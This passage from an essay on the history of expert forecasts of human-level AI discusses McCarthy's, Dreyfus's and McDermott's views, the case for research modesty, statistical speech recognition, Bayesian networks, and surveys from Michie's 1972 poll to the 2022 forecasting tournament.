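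He was also definite when he thought he had grounds to be. In the same answer he expected programs that classify cases by rules of thumb to become economically important in five to ten years, along with industrial robots that could see. He doubted that household servant robots would arrive within fifty years. In 2004 he said that humans could make computers do anything that humans can do, and that neither a thousandfold increase in speed nor bigger neural networks would be enough without new ideas. He would not have said these things if he had only wanted to avoid embarrassment, or told an interviewer that human-level AI might be five years away if he had respected a taboo.

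McCarthy's interval is incomplete as a forecast, though, because he did not say how the probability was spread within it. Suppose he was certain that human-level AI would take between 5 and 500 years. If every year in that range is equally likely, the chance of it arriving within fifty years, by 2037, is 45 out of 495, or about 9%. If the uncertainty is about the order of magnitude, so that 5 to 50 years is as likely as 50 to 500, the chance is 50%. These probabilities are almost the same as those of the two forecasters in the Brier score example. If human-level AI arrives by 2037, the first reading scores about 0.83 and the second 0.25. If it does not, they score about 0.01 and 0.25. McCarthy's statement could therefore turn out to be a bad forecast or a fairly good one, depending on how it is read.

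McCarthy's theory makes the lack of any change between 1987 and 2004 less suspicious than it looks, even though the lower end of the original interval had passed in 1992. If the missing ideas have the same small chance of appearing every year, a long wait without them does not bring them any closer, and the right interval in 2004 is the same as it was in 1987. Strictly, this holds only for someone who knows the yearly chance. Someone unsure of it should expect a somewhat longer wait after each decade without them.

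A wide interval becomes an evasion when the speaker uses it to justify ignoring its near end. Aaronson recognised that he had done this. He had described his uncertainty in 2009 as being "in the exponent", which taken literally means that tens, hundreds and thousands of years all deserved serious weight. He later wrote that in practice he had used radical ignorance as an excuse to assume that everything would stay basically the same. McCarthy's interval was too reticent to be a forecast, but it was honest. Nothing suggests that he made Aaronson's mistake about his own research, since he kept working towards human-level AI and telling others how to do so.

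### Which label fits which people

Almost no one can be described as calibrated. Of the early forecasters, Irving John Good came closest to making a forecast that could be scored, because he gave ranges and said how likely he thought anyone was to build the machine at all. Herbert Simon gave dates without probabilities. Between the mid-1970s and 2010, academic researchers published too few probabilities about human-level AI to show whether the field was calibrated.

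Reticence describes Lighthill, who in 1972 declined to speculate beyond the twentieth century, and McCarthy from the late 1970s to 2004. It probably also describes many researchers of the later 1970s and 1980s, who had just seen their leaders' forecasts fail and had no better evidence for new ones. Neither reticence nor taboo describes the larger number who worked on scheduling, speech or credit decisions, especially from the 1990s on, because they were specialists and the question of human-level machines did not come up in their work.

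There was a limited taboo. From the early 1990s the word "AI" could harm a grant application, and sometime before 2014 Nilsson heard colleagues say that grand aims would endanger the field's reputation. This pressure affected ambitions and vocabulary, but it affected famous people less and did not keep the subject out of the field's magazine. It is clearest in the reaction to Bostrom in 2016, when the older restraint about denials had gone. The AI100 panel and Boden made confident predictions of their own about human-level machines rather than showing modesty.

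## The argument that modesty was good scientific discipline

Whatever mixture of motives kept academic researchers quiet about human-level AI, they may still have been right to keep quiet. The usual defence of them rests on four premises:

- The early forecasts failed because researchers treated success on a simple problem as the first step to solving the general one, and this was still a mistake decades later.
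- No theory connected a result in the laboratory with a date, so any forecast would have been a guess.
- Overclaiming costs a field its funding and its credibility.
- The progress that did come was the work of people who chose narrow problems and measured how well they were doing.

On this view, a researcher who spent the 1990s lowering a speech recogniser's error rate and said nothing about human-level machines was behaving as a scientist should. Each premise is at least partly true, but together they don't fully justify the field's silence about such machines.

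### Mistaking the first step

Hubert Dreyfus, then a philosopher at MIT, wrote an early and detailed account of what was going wrong in AI research. His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), was for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Dreyfus looked at programs for playing games, solving problems, translating languages and recognising patterns. In each area, he found that researchers had striking early success with simple cases, predicted more, and then made little progress as the cases got harder.

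Dreyfus thought the methods that had solved the simple cases could not handle the hard ones. A chess program counted out thousands of possible moves, whereas a strong player first notices a promising part of the board and only then starts counting. People also use context to settle what an ambiguous sentence means, and they pick out the essential features of a problem before trying to solve it. Dreyfus saw no reason to expect faster counting to produce any of these abilities, and he compared the field's claims of progress to the first man to climb a tree claiming he was getting closer to the moon.

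Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov counted against him, since it won largely by counting out moves at enormous speed. But the win also supported his main point, because Deep Blue could only play chess, and nobody found a way to extend its methods to translation or conversation. The 1982 Fortune article that Muehlhauser quotes had already called the mistake the "first-step fallacy", and explained that people who tried to take the next step usually ran into the combinatorial explosion.

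Drew McDermott, who later warned of an AI winter, showed how researchers' choice of words encouraged the fallacy. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), he complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed that those parts understood something. He suggested substituting a meaningless label such as "G0034" to see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that the program understood. His best example was Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver of the late 1950s, which compared the current state of a puzzle with the goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. Its name made each solved puzzle look like a small instance of a general ability. McDermott proposed calling it a "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which would not have suggested such an ability.

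McDermott also attacked papers that described the program the author hoped to write when only a preliminary version was running. He asked colleagues to publish careful accounts of their failures. He knew the field's reputation was at stake, and wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". But his remedy was accurate description, and a researcher could follow all of his advice and still say that the aim was a machine with human abilities and that nobody was close to building one.

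When Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report in 2016, he expected little from a philosopher trained on Heidegger. He found the criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though he admitted that he could not read them without knowing what happened later. AI researchers had rarely replied to Dreyfus, and often misrepresented him when they did. Muehlhauser also noticed that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a digital computer when he meant that it was impossible for one programmed with the methods of the time.

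Dreyfus had good reasons to doubt programs built from explicit rules and searches, but those reasons did not apply to every way of using a computer. Claude Shannon, whom Dreyfus cited as a fellow sceptic, was more careful at a panel discussion in 1961. He said that computers were good at long sequences of calculation and bad at pattern recognition, judgment and insight. He suggested that these might need another type of machine, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a function that was easy to describe. He thought such a machine might be very hard for people to invent. The large neural networks that came fifty years later fit his description fairly well.

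So the premise was sound for as long as researchers relied on rules. Once they began to train programs on data, they could not just reuse the answer from 1965 and had to ask again whether success on simple cases would carry over to harder ones. They could still make the old mistake. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, the physicist and AI researcher Savannah Thais (2024) recounts that the language model BERT did well on a test of understanding arguments, but other researchers discovered that it had picked up on accidental statistical cues in the test questions. McDermott had warned about names like "argument comprehension".

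### No theory, but still a range

Nobody in 1976 could have said how many years sooner human-level AI would arrive because of a better translation program. An astronomer can date an eclipse because a theory connects the present positions of the sun and moon with their future ones. AI had no comparable theory. The few people who extrapolated computing power up to the level of the brain had at best an incomplete one, because they had to assume that somebody would know what to program by the time the hardware was ready.

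Thais applies a strict version of this standard to present-day AI. She counts any claim about what AI can do as hype unless reproducible experiments or mathematical proof support it, and calls the expectation of AGI in the near future perhaps the most widespread such belief. The standard suits claims about existing products, but no claim about an unbuilt machine, hopeful or dismissive, could meet it.

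There is an alternative to silence, which is to state the guess as a wide range of probabilities. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a method in the eighteenth century for cases with almost nothing to go on. Suppose that the yearly chance of success is fixed but unknown, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. After n years without success, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

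m / (n + m + 1)

Applied in 1976, after twenty years of failure, this formula gives a 49% chance of human-level AI within the next twenty years and a 70% chance within fifty. Most people would start out more sceptical than that. If someone reflects that scepticism by adding a hundred hypothetical earlier years of failure, the chances fall to 14% and 29%.

A defender of modesty can fairly point out that the same evidence has produced both 49% and 14%, so the result depends mostly on the assumption. No journal would have had reason to print either number as a finding. But even the sceptic's version leaves more than one chance in four of human-level AI by 2026. A forecaster would have needed a positive reason to think the problem almost insoluble to put the chance near zero, and a lack of theory is not such a reason.

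The field could also easily have collected its members' guesses, and once did. In the 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence in computers within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Nobody seems to have asked how confident they were. Muehlhauser knew of no other survey of experts on the subject until 2005, so anyone who wanted to know what researchers privately expected in the meantime had to rely on remarks by famous people.

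A better reason for reluctance was that the public might ignore the range, much as later writers dropped Good's condition and Life probably misquoted Minsky. A researcher who had watched this happen might well refuse to give a journalist any number. That is a sensible precaution, but a professional association could still have polled its members every few years.

### Did talk of human-level AI cost the field its funding?

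Senator draws the conventional lesson from the collapse of the expert-system market in the late 1980s. He writes that researchers let their excitement override careful analysis, which led to an AI winter, and that researchers must therefore be measured in their claims about today's language models. But the causes he lists have little to do with human-level AI. Companies sold empty expert-system "shells" to customers who wanted software that already contained the knowledge for their line of business. Many of the programs automated only a small part of a job. A program that diagnosed illnesses, for instance, saved doctors little effort because diagnosis is a small part of their work. Some projects failed for the same reasons other software projects fail. The vendors had promised savings, and customers left when the savings did not come.

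Britain in 1973 is a better example for defenders of modesty, because Lighthill did criticize the field for its grand predictions before funding fell. But modest forecasts would only have spared researchers some embarrassment. They would not have given Lighthill better results to report.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that neural networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. According to Russell and Norvig's history, which Muehlhauser summarises, funding for neural network research soon dwindled to almost nothing. The proof was correct, but networks with more layers do not have the same limitations. Sponsors and researchers who gave up on the whole approach generalised too far from a simple case, much as the optimists had, but in the opposite direction.

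Overclaiming often brings in money in the short run. Thais describes a "novelty trap", in which wealthy sponsors expect quick returns, so researchers exaggerate how fast and original their work is and say less about whether it is safe or reliable. She adds that talk of AGI has attracted a great deal of investment. Her clearest examples of broken promises concern a product, the self-driving car. In 2015 Elon Musk called self-driving almost a solved problem, and two years later the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said the industry could achieve it "right now".

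The laboratory or company that makes a promise collects the money, while everyone in the field shares the loss of trust if the promise fails. Groups usually benefit from a norm in this situation, so a norm against exaggeration is justified. However, the exaggerations that did most of the damage concerned products and funded projects, which the modesty norm did not cover. Someone who said in 1990 that human-level AI might take anywhere from ten to two hundred years, and that no existing system was close, would not have promised sponsors anything.

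### Speech, probability and handwriting

The most attractive part of the defence is its account of where progress came from. While the field was unfashionable, several groups solved problems that its founders had failed to solve, mostly without discussing human-level AI. Haigh tells much of this story in Communications of the ACM.

Researchers in the 1970s expected that a computer would need to know about the world in order to process language. In "Time flies like an arrow", the word "flies" is a verb. In "Fruit flies like a banana", it is a noun, and readers can tell only because they know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Frederick Jelinek's speech group at IBM got round the problem with probabilities. Given a recording, the program looked for the sequence of words that made this product as large as possible:

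P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor is the probability that someone speaking those words would make that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say those words. IBM estimated the second by counting how often each word followed others in a huge collection of text. "Eight o'clock" and "ate o'clock" sound the same, but "eight o'clock" is more probable because "o'clock" follows "eight" more often than it follows "ate".

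Large collections of text were hard to find before the web. IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents, which it had digitized while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. Jelinek joked that the system improved whenever he fired a linguist. By about 1992 statistical methods had replaced handwritten rules in most language research, and by the end of the decade people could dictate to an ordinary home computer.

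Shared evaluation tasks helped these methods to spread. From the later 1980s, DARPA had competing speech groups train their systems on the same recordings, and a government standards laboratory then tested them all on recordings they had not heard. The usual measure was the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

If a system gets one word wrong and drops another in a ten-word sentence, its error rate is 20%. Organisers set up similar contests for extracting facts from news reports, searching documents and, later, labelling photographs. A sponsor could see which method was ahead without understanding any of them. Nobody could improve a score by calling part of a program "UNDERSTAND", so the contests enforced some of the discipline McDermott had wanted. People could still misread the scores. Thais notes that ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs,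 took its categories from one dictionary-like database, so a high score measures skill with those categories, not visual recognition in general.

Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks dealt with a different problem, how to reason from uncertain evidence. Some expert systems attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but calculated it by arbitrary rules. In Pearl's diagrams, each fact is a point, with an arrow to every fact that directly depends on it. Each fact also has a table of its probabilities given the facts that point to it. Suppose a car fails to start whenever its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and for no other reason, and that each has an independent 10% chance. When the car fails to start, the probability of a flat battery rises from 10% to 53%. If the driver then finds that the tank is empty, it drops back to 10%, because the empty tank already explains the failure.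 Expert systems that only added up evidence for each conclusion could not make this correction.

The diagram also requires far fewer probabilities than a complete table. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a billion ways, and a complete table would need an entry for nearly every one. If each fact depends directly on no more than three others, the diagram needs at most 240 entries. Calculating with a densely connected network can still take too long, but Pearl had found a way to avoid much of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described.

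Bell Labs returned to neural networks in the mid-1980s to read handwritten digits. When a network with several layers of weights gave a wrong answer, nobody had known which weights were responsible. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented a solution called back-propagation. After the network produces an answer, the program measures the error and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. It then adjusts every weight slightly and repeats the process over thousands of examples. The US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes, supplied the examples for Bell Labs. Yann LeCun and colleagues there also made their network apply the same small set of weights across the whole image, so that it could recognise a stroke wherever it appeared. By 1996 commercial machines were using the technology to read cheques.

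Measurement clearly helped with speech and handwriting recognition. Pearl's work fits the defence less well, because he proposed a general language for reasoning under uncertainty rather than solving a narrow problem or getting the top score on a benchmark. Stuart Russell compared the importance of that language to that of George Boole's algebra of logic.

It is also hard to credit academic AI's modesty with results that came from outside the field. IBM went into speech recognition because it hoped to sell more mainframes. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and many neural network researchers had trained as engineers or physicists. Haigh argues that AI became more pluralistic once people lost faith in its dominant approaches, which made room for new ideas. Two general conferences had once dominated the field, but by the early 2010s there were about a dozen specialised ones. Some of the new ideas,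 such as Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots, came with ambitious talk about the nature of intelligence. The collapse of the consensus about methods would have made room for new ideas whether or not researchers talked about their final goal.

### Laboratories that declared the goal

From 2010 a few new laboratories said openly that they aimed to build general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London that year to "solve intelligence". Legg and Marcus Hutter had already published a mathematical definition of universal intelligence. Under it, an agent's score depends on how well it achieves goals across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. OpenAI followed in 2015. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard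 differs somewhat from one based on most intellectual work, because it counts the work people will pay for.

Neither laboratory suffered for its ambition. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. OpenAI trained ever larger models to predict the next word in a text, and released ChatGPT in 2022. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired the 2026 AI100 panel, as saying that general-purpose AI tools had gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality" since 2021.

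Ambition explains only part of this. Both laboratories had far more money and computing power than a university department. According to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, citing Stanford's annual statistics, companies produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, a type of neural network key to these models, and tested it on machine translation. Both laboratories also built on the patient work of the quiet decades. OpenAI's models predict words, as IBM's system did, and learn by back-propagation, as Bell Labs' did.

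Laboratories that openly pursued general intelligence also measured their progress. DeepMind tested AlphaFold in a contest held every two years, in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. This is the shared evaluation task at its best, and DeepMind won it while talking constantly about general intelligence. Declaring the goal may have helped, since it attracted investors and researchers who wanted to pursue it. The defenders of modesty are right that narrow, measurable problems are a good way to make progress, but researchers could work on them and be open about where they hoped the work would lead.

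### The defence of modesty now

The largest AI companies now announce that they are building AGI, so today's defenders of modesty can hardly recommend silence. Instead they argue about whether AGI is a good goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes the most thorough case that it is not. Its sixteen authors, from universities, companies and non-profit organisations, want the field to pursue many specific goals and to let far more people help choose them.

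Their complaint begins with how people talk about AGI as if they agreed on what it was, and so do not notice that they want different things. OpenAI's charter defines it by the work a system can do, but the press reported in 2024 that the company had agreed with Microsoft to count AGI as achieved only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. "General" can mean that a system does many tasks, that developers could train it for any task, or that it copes with data unlike anything in its training. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight such meanings, and point out that most papers that rely on the idea never define it.

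Vague goals lead to bad experiments. A researcher who wants to test a hypothesis has to say beforehand what result would count against it. If the hypothesis is that a system is a step towards AGI, almost any good result can count as support, and the researcher can report an accidental discovery as if it had been planned. This is the first-step fallacy again, and it is so hard to catch because the goal is vague.

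Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that anyone who defines AGI by economic value has already decided what machines are for, even though the definition looks technical. They add that because companies pursue AGI with vast amounts of computing power, only a few rich organisations get to set the field's direction. They cite the long neglect of neural networks as a warning about what happens when a field puts everything into one agenda, as the AI industry once did with expert systems.

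Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the objection that the field could keep AGI as a goal and define it better, and concede that they cannot rule this out. They reply that people want the term because it offers a single vision for everyone, and that "intelligence" and "generality" are so attractive that no definition will stop the hype. This is plausible as a prediction about marketing but weaker as an argument about research. If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is surely harder to define than AGI and at least as easy for a company to use in its marketing.

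The field's main professional association took a milder position. Its president, Francesca Rossi, brought together 24 experienced researchers to assess the field on 17 topics for the report AAAI (2025). The chapter on ethics and safety, which Conitzer co-chaired, repeats his account of how the field grew careful and adds that philosophers such as Bostrom took over speculating about the future. The association also surveyed its community and received 475 replies, two-thirds of them from academics.

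Of those who answered the questions on AGI, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Teun van der Weij, who posted the figures online, adds that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, while 23% preferred pursuing it directly. On reasoning, 61.8% estimated that to reach human level, a system would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on logic and explicit rules. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only slightly more than half took the questions on reasoning, so these percentages may not represent all 475 respondents, let alone the whole field.

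Some people who doubted scaling did not think human-level AI was remote, since a researcher can expect the leading method to fail and another to succeed. The technology site TechSpot reports that Stuart Russell, who had long warned about superhuman machines, criticised the vast investments in scaling.

Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports the AI100 panel's judgment that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years and that AI is already transforming mathematics and software development, which people had believed were beyond its reach. This counts against the estimate that human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. The greatest gains have come from models that learn from data, though a model that writes a proof for a symbolic program to check does use both approaches. The panel's findings also undercut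 Thais's 2024 suggestion that language models might be of limited practical use. Because a claim's boldness turned out to be a poor guide to whether it was hype, each claim has to be judged on its evidence.

It is harder to judge whether the 76% were right. The AI100 panel thinks that building ever larger models is running into shortages of data and computing power, and that developers are turning to models that spend more time reasoning about each problem. Since developers changed the approach as well as its scale, later progress does not show that scaling alone would have been enough. But progress did continue, so people were wrong to read the survey as meaning that it would soon stall.

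The 77% were stating a priority, which no result could refute. The complaints about power have become stronger. According to Smith's summary, frontier development is concentrated in a few American and Chinese organisations, and the public has little say in how they develop a technology that is reshaping billions of lives.

The argument about definitions also holds, and it now has practical consequences. Constantin reports that the AI100 panel concluded AI was "not yet paying its way", with little sign of a payoff in companies' returns or national economic statistics. A machine could therefore pass a test based on most intellectual work while remaining far from passing one that requires $100 billion in profits for its owner. It could pass both and still fail Nilsson's employment test, which also covers manual jobs.

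## How the cautious expectations compare with what happened

Researchers who had no theory to forecast from could still have had a good sense of how long human-level AI would take, but this is hard to check because most of them never wrote their expectations down. The evidence is one poll from the start of the period, a series of surveys from its last years and after, and some short-range forecasts from the 2020s that have come due. So far, the distant dates that cautious people expected look fairly good, but the cautious short-range forecasts do not.

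### The poll of 1972

Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory was put at risk by Lighthill's report, ran the 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists. Of those polled, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50.

The fifty years ended in 2022. No machine could do most human intellectual work by then, so more than half the respondents had been too optimistic, and the most cautious group had made the most accurate predictions.

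That ranking slightly overstates the cautious group's accuracy. "More than 50 years" covers expectations of both 55 and 500 years. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, a respondent who said 50 years will have missed by eight, while one who chose "more than 50" but expected 200 will have chosen the correct option and missed by 142. Katja Grace, who later ran the largest surveys of AI researchers, re-examined the poll in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015). She counted 63 answers with a median of 50 years, longer than in almost all later surveys, where the median was usually 30 to 40 years. Michie seems to have offered only five options, so some people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up.

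Grace concluded that researchers' expectations roughly matched modern ones within sixteen years of the Dartmouth workshop. This contradicts the old joke that AI has always been twenty years away. Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast ended in 1980, whereas the median respondent in 1972 chose a date that may turn out to be wrong by only a decade or two.

The poll is still a single result, and Michie did not ask for probabilities. A share of respondents is not a probability, since every respondent could have been very unsure. If we treat the shares as the group's probabilities anyway, the group gave human-level AI about a 58% chance of arriving by 2022. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But events with a 58% chance fail to happen 42% of the time, so one failure is weak evidence that 58% was a bad estimate.

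Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) used an approach that would have been easier to check in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They judged machines "still remote" from the complexity of human thought, then listed products that AI research might lead to and asked specialists when each would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. If the field had kept collecting such forecasts and checking them as their dates passed, it would have learned how good its members were at forecasting.

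### Three decades without another poll

Nobody kept asking for predictions about human-level machines, at least until 2005. Grace points out that the 63 answers Michie received outnumber all the pre-2005 predictions in the collection Muehlhauser examined.

For most of the time the modesty norm was in force, there are almost no forecasts to compare with the outcome. We don't know whether researchers shortened their estimates when back-propagation made it practical to train networks with several layers, or lengthened them when the market for expert systems collapsed. Hans Moravec and David Waltz made the only three forecasts in the collection from between 1971 and 1992, and nobody knows how many colleagues agreed with them. Small conference polls in 2006 and 2009 began to fill the gap in the record, but attendees had often come because the subject interested them.

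### What the collected predictions can show

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) is the best-known attempt to judge past forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala started with 257 predictions about AI that the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI or something near it. Armstrong turned each into a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

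Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test two popular explanations of bad forecasts. The first is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that forecasters like to say fifteen to twenty-five years, which is soon enough to make their work seem important and late enough that nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. The data fit this explanation slightly better, since 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

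Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, which would mean that knowing about AI was no help in forecasting it. That finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data recorded how each forecaster had reached a prediction, but not whether the forecaster was an expert. The comparison had counted as expert the 62 predictions labelled "expert authority", which seems to have meant relying on expert intuition without giving further reasons. Irving John Good, Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec were therefore in both groups, because each had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

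When Armstrong then sorted the forecasters properly, 27% of predictions by mainstream AI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% among people working on AGI and 47% among futurists. Mainstream researchers were also more likely than the AGI group to name a date over 75 years away (23% compared with 8%). The groups are tiny, but the academics do look more cautious.

A worse problem is that the predictions came disproportionately from a few groups. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace worked, cut the 95 predictions to 65 for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* by removing duplicates, survey results that the original compilers had counted as one person's prediction, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. The rest were still not a fair sample of researchers. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a circle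 of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

People who volunteer a date in public tend to have something exciting to announce. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half the surveys gave later dates, with a difference on the order of a decade. Published forecasts therefore make the field look more optimistic than it was. Still, the founders' optimism does show up in the forecasts. All six from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being above or below the median, all six would fall below it once in 64 times.

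Armstrong and Sotala's explanation of why human-level AI is so hard to forecast doesn't depend on the faulty comparison. People become good at judgments when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone forecasting human-level AI may never find out. They also distinguish between progress that comes from steady work and progress that needs a new idea. Engineers could predict the growth of computing power quite well, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a great problem.

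Their example of such a problem was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In August 2026, when Anthropic announced an AI result on a related question, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution than the week before. Three months later, an AI-assisted proof settled it. Armstrong and Sotala were right that nobody could have given the date, but that did not mean the date was far off.

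### Etzioni's poll of 2016

By 2016, leading members of the field were willing to answer a question about superhuman machines anonymously. In March of that year, the AAAI sent a one-question survey on behalf of Oren Etzioni to 193 of its fellows, whom it chooses for significant and sustained contributions to AI. Etzioni objected that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* relied mainly on surveys of AI researchers for its data on when human-level AI would arrive. The question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. This is a far higher bar than human-level AI.

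AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results for the 80 fellows who replied:

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The ten years ended in March 2026 without a machine that met Bostrom's definition, so the fellows were right not to choose the first option. The 25-year period ends in 2041, and nobody can confirm before then that the 54 who said "more than 25 years" were right. They will be wrong only if superintelligence comes sooner. The 20 who said "never" made the riskiest prediction, because it covers all future research.

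The form also didn't record how sure respondents were. A fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and one who saw a 1% chance would both reasonably have ticked "more than 25 years", though they disagree about most of what matters here.

Etzioni treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and presented the poll as showing that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), replied that Etzioni had not asked about threats, and that the same numbers would support a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll. Etzioni responded that scientists should assess statements about AI's risks using data, and that time would tell. The fellows' caution about dates has held up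 so far. Etzioni's reading of it also assumed that a date more than 25 years away is too distant to think about.

Dafoe and Russell also argued that the poll agreed with the surveys Bostrom had used, which appear in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Unlike Michie and Etzioni, they asked for probabilities. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

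### Tasks, occupations and moving medians

Much larger surveys followed. For the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three colleagues got answers from 352 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance of this within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

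Grace's team also asked some participants when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the combined answer was about 120 years. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every task in every occupation, so this date should be about the same as the one for tasks. Instead, the forecasts differed by roughly 75 years depending on whether the question was about tasks or jobs.

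Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues still found the gap when they surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of a particular surgeon or priest, and of everything a machine would have to do to replace that person. Researchers asked for the probability by a given year also tended to imply later dates than those asked for the year at a given probability.

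It is hard to know what experts really expected. In 2016, a journalist could have cited the same survey to report either that the field expected machines to overtake people in the 2060s or that it expected this in the 2130s. The discrepancy probably means that many respondents had no settled forecast and produced one on the spot, which would be unsurprising in a field where people seldom discussed the subject.

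The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Grace and colleagues tried to measure this kind of bias and found that most groups they could compare responded at similar rates. Even if optimists were overrepresented, respondents were still too cautious about some things. In 2016, their median date for a machine that could write a good high-school essay was 2026, but ChatGPT was doing it by the end of 2022.

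The date by which surveyed researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks hardly moved between the 2016 survey and the 2022 one, which put it at 2060, although the transformer, AlphaFold and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 all appeared in between. In the year to October 2023, that date moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey covered more conferences and journals, which may explain some of the change. But it looks as though many researchers reconsidered only after ChatGPT had made the progress hard to overlook.

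### Forecasts that have come due

None of these surveys can be scored yet on its main question. Many forecasts about the near future would better test whether cautious people underestimate AI. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups did about equally well.

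On AI, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters expected less. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers three tests of language models. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. A fourth question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) called that result even more surprising. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

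| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Any one of these could be bad luck, but four together are harder to excuse. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of the probabilities. For the specialists this is

0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.002

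or about 1 in 500. For the superforecasters it is about 1 in 32,000.

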